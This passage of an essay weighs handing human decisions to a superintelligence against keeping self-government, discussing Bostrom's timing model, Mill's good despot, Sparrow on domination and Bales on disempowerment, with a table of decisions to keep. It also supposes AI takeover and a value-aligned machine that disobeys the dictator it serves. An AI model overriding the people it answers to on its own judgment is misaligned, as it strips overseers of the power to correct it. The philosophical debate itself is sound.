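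Those limits mean that somebody else decides what the tools will do. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) argues that the people who set an AI's moral constraints may be using the AI to coerce its users. Whether they are depends on the circumstances. A patient whose assistant won't discuss assisted dying loses little if he can ask another one, but he loses a lot if every licensed assistant has the same rule. The paper treats this potential coercion as a reason to put the rules under democratic control, even if experts would write better ones.

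### The case for better results

Many people care more about being cured than about being consulted. If a machine makes far fewer errors than doctors, as Microsoft's system did on its hardest cases, a rule that doctors must decide will cause some patients' deaths. The same could be true of road safety, famine relief and much of what governments do.

Delay costs lives too. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that 170,000 people die every day, and compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. In his simplest model, people now have an average of 40 years left and would have 1,400 with the medicine that a superintelligence could invent. If *x* is the probability that launching it kills everyone, launching it immediately raises life expectancy as long as

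(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%. If the new medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. His more detailed models often favour a short delay to make the system safer.

Aguirre concedes that cures would take longer with tools and calls this "a real cost", but argues that humanity can wait until superintelligence is safe and that almost everyone would still get the benefits. But about 62 million people die each year, so about 620 million would die during a ten-year wait, equal to about 7.5% of the people now alive.

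Bostrom's 97% comes from comparing superintelligence with never having it, but tools might find the same cures later. Suppose they took ten years longer, neither route risked a catastrophe, and the cures could have saved everyone who died in the meantime. By Bostrom's figures, waiting would reduce average life expectancy from 1,400 years to about 1,305. Waiting would then be worthwhile, on average, if having no say in decisions made each year of life more than about 7% worse. Many people might value self-government that much. But the loss would be uneven, because a woman of 85 would probably die before the cures arrived so that her grandchildren could govern themselves.

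Bostrom counts only the interests of people already alive. Including later generations would make a ten-year delay look much less harmful, since they would get the cures either way. They would also have to live with any loss of self-government that their ancestors couldn't reverse.

Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* makes a more cheerful case for results. It predicts that machines will make more and more corporate decisions until they run the world, and that they will cater to people better than people do and be motivated to do so "at least for a while". Defenders of self-government would ask what people could do once that motivation ended.

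### The case for self-government

The philosopher John Stuart Mill answered a version of the argument from results in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). People in his day commonly said that a good despot would be the best form of government. Mill replied that the despot would have to be all-seeing as well as good, since he would need to follow every branch of administration in every district. He then granted that such a despot could exist and could provide good laws, fair courts and light taxes, and asked what would become of the people. The despot would be "managing the entire affairs of a mentally passive people".

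Mill argued that people develop their abilities by using them for a purpose. Hardly anyone thinks hard about a question when the answer will have no effect. People under a good despot would still run their households, and a few would study science for pleasure, but the public would lose its knowledge of larger matters and its interest in them. Their sympathies would shrink too, because someone who has nothing to do for her country stops caring about it. He even thought a good despot more harmful than a bad one in an advanced country, because people under a bad one keep enough spirit to rebel.

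His evidence was weak, consisting mostly of sweeping claims about history, some of them contemptuous of "Oriental" peoples. And most citizens of a large democracy already decide very little about national affairs, yet many think hard about their work, friends and children. A superintelligence that governed well might leave them more time for all three. The argument is more convincing about how people come to have aims. The minister might never form a view on hip and cataract patients if a machine always chose for her. If nobody ever had to choose, people might form fewer and fewer wishes for an aligned system to follow.

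Mill also considered a despot who keeps absolute power in reserve but lets people debate and govern themselves. He thought this would remove much of the harm. But public opinion would sooner or later turn against the despot, who would then have to either suppress it or give way and become a constitutional king. Until then, people would know that they were free only because the despot allowed it.

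Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that people aren't free if they can do as they like only because someone more powerful permits it. He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, even if it never does. A dog is still under its owner's power even if the owner is kind and lets it run wherever it likes. On this view, a government's power is compatible with freedom because citizens can contest what it does and, in the end, overthrow it. People couldn't overthrow a superintelligence, so Sparrow concludes that even a friendly one would make them unfree. He accepts that people can use AI as a tool to achieve their own goals.

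Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that Sparrow's reasoning would also give people a reason to hope that God doesn't exist. A perfectly good God could interfere whenever he liked too, and nobody could vote him out. Anyone who would welcome such a God has to reject part of Sparrow's argument. This is a good reply to the claim that domination is always bad enough to outweigh everything else. It is less reassuring about machines, because the example defines God as good, while a machine's goodness depends on engineers who may have made a mistake.

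People might make mistakes in handing over decisions, or the system they hand them to might, so they have a practical reason to keep power, whatever their theory of freedom. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* gives the example of central banks. Elected politicians let a bank set interest rates without consulting them, which is acceptable partly because they can change its mandate and occasionally do. A formal power to override is not enough if nobody is able to use it. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) adds that detecting more errors than people do doesn't give a machine the right to decide which ones to correct. If such a machine governed, only its developers and operators would still be able to correct errors.

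The people whose decisions are kept may be the last to notice that something is wrong. In 1900 British women couldn't vote for Parliament. If Parliament had owned a superintelligence that carried out its members' wishes, the machine could have kept the law as it was with no trouble from protesters. Dynamic alignment would have helped only once the members had changed their minds, and they did so largely because of people outside Parliament.

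### When people are the problem

This history can also support the opposite conclusion. Human decisions kept women from voting for centuries, and in many countries they still leave most people with little say. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes several meanings of "disempowerment". In domination, AI holds illegitimate power over people. In incapacitation, people lose the ability to build a good life for themselves. In disenfranchisement, humanity loses its influence over where civilization goes. Disenfranchisement takes power from dictators as well as voters, and Bales notes that a cruel dictator's loss of control differs from the loss of democratic control. The dictator's prisoners might gain a great deal if a machine ended his rule.

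Animals have even less to gain from human self-government, because they can't vote and a society that gives every adult an equal vote could still treat them terribly. If their suffering matters morally, they belong in the broad alignment target that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe.

These are serious objections to the idea that human decisions are good simply because humans make them. But they don't favour an intent-aligned superintelligence, which would serve whoever already had the power to give it orders. The dictator's prisoner needs a value-aligned machine that disobeys the dictator, and somebody would have to build it and get its values right. If they got them wrong, the prisoner would again have a ruler whom nobody could overthrow. Mill understood why frustrated reformers are tempted by a strong ruler, but he would excuse a temporary dictatorship only if the dictator used all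 his power to remove the obstacles to people's freedom.

### What people might hand over

The arguments for self-government don't apply equally to every decision. Whether people should keep one depends on what they think is valuable about deciding:

| Decision | If only results matter | If taking part matters | If the power to correct mistakes matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing illness or balancing a power grid | Hand it over once the machine does better | Hand it over, since few people ever took part | Hand it over, but let outsiders inspect the failures |
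| Choosing one's own treatment | Hand it over if the machine knows what the patient cares about | Keep it | Hand it over if the patient can take it back |
| Going to war | Hand it over if the machine judges better | Keep it | Keep it, because nobody can undo the deaths |
| Changing the constitution | Hand it over if the machine writes better ones | Keep it | Keep it, because it settles who can correct everything else |
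| Bringing up children | Hand it over if the children do better | Keep it | Keep it in many different hands |
| Deciding what to value | Keep at least part of it, because someone must say what a good result is | Keep it | Keep it |

War is a harder case than the table suggests. Aguirre counts life-and-death decisions and court judgments among those where automation is likely to violate moral or legal principles, even in a world of tool AI. But a night-watchman superintelligence that prevented invasions would take away the decision to start one. People living next to an aggressive country might be very glad to give up that decision, because they mostly experience it as somebody else's.

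Parents might gladly let a machine teach fractions or watch for signs of illness, but few would let it decide whether their daughter grows up religious, even if it could show whether religious children are happier. Part of the reason is that parents want to raise their children themselves. Everyone else also has a reason to want these decisions left to parents. Millions of families make different mistakes, and their children can later compare how they were raised, but a single system that raised a whole generation could give all of them the same blind spot, leaving nobody who had grown up without it.

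Someone who cares only about results can't hand a machine the question of what to value as easily as other questions, because the machine can't produce better results until something settles what counts as better. If there are moral facts it could discover, the machine might settle this itself, and people would then have to decide whether to believe it. If there aren't, its answer would come from its developers, its operator or its training data.

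People can also make some of these choices individually. One patient can leave his treatment entirely to a machine while another chooses his own. But a country can't hand its constitution to a machine for only the citizens who want that, and if the handover can't be reversed, the current citizens are also deciding for children not yet born.
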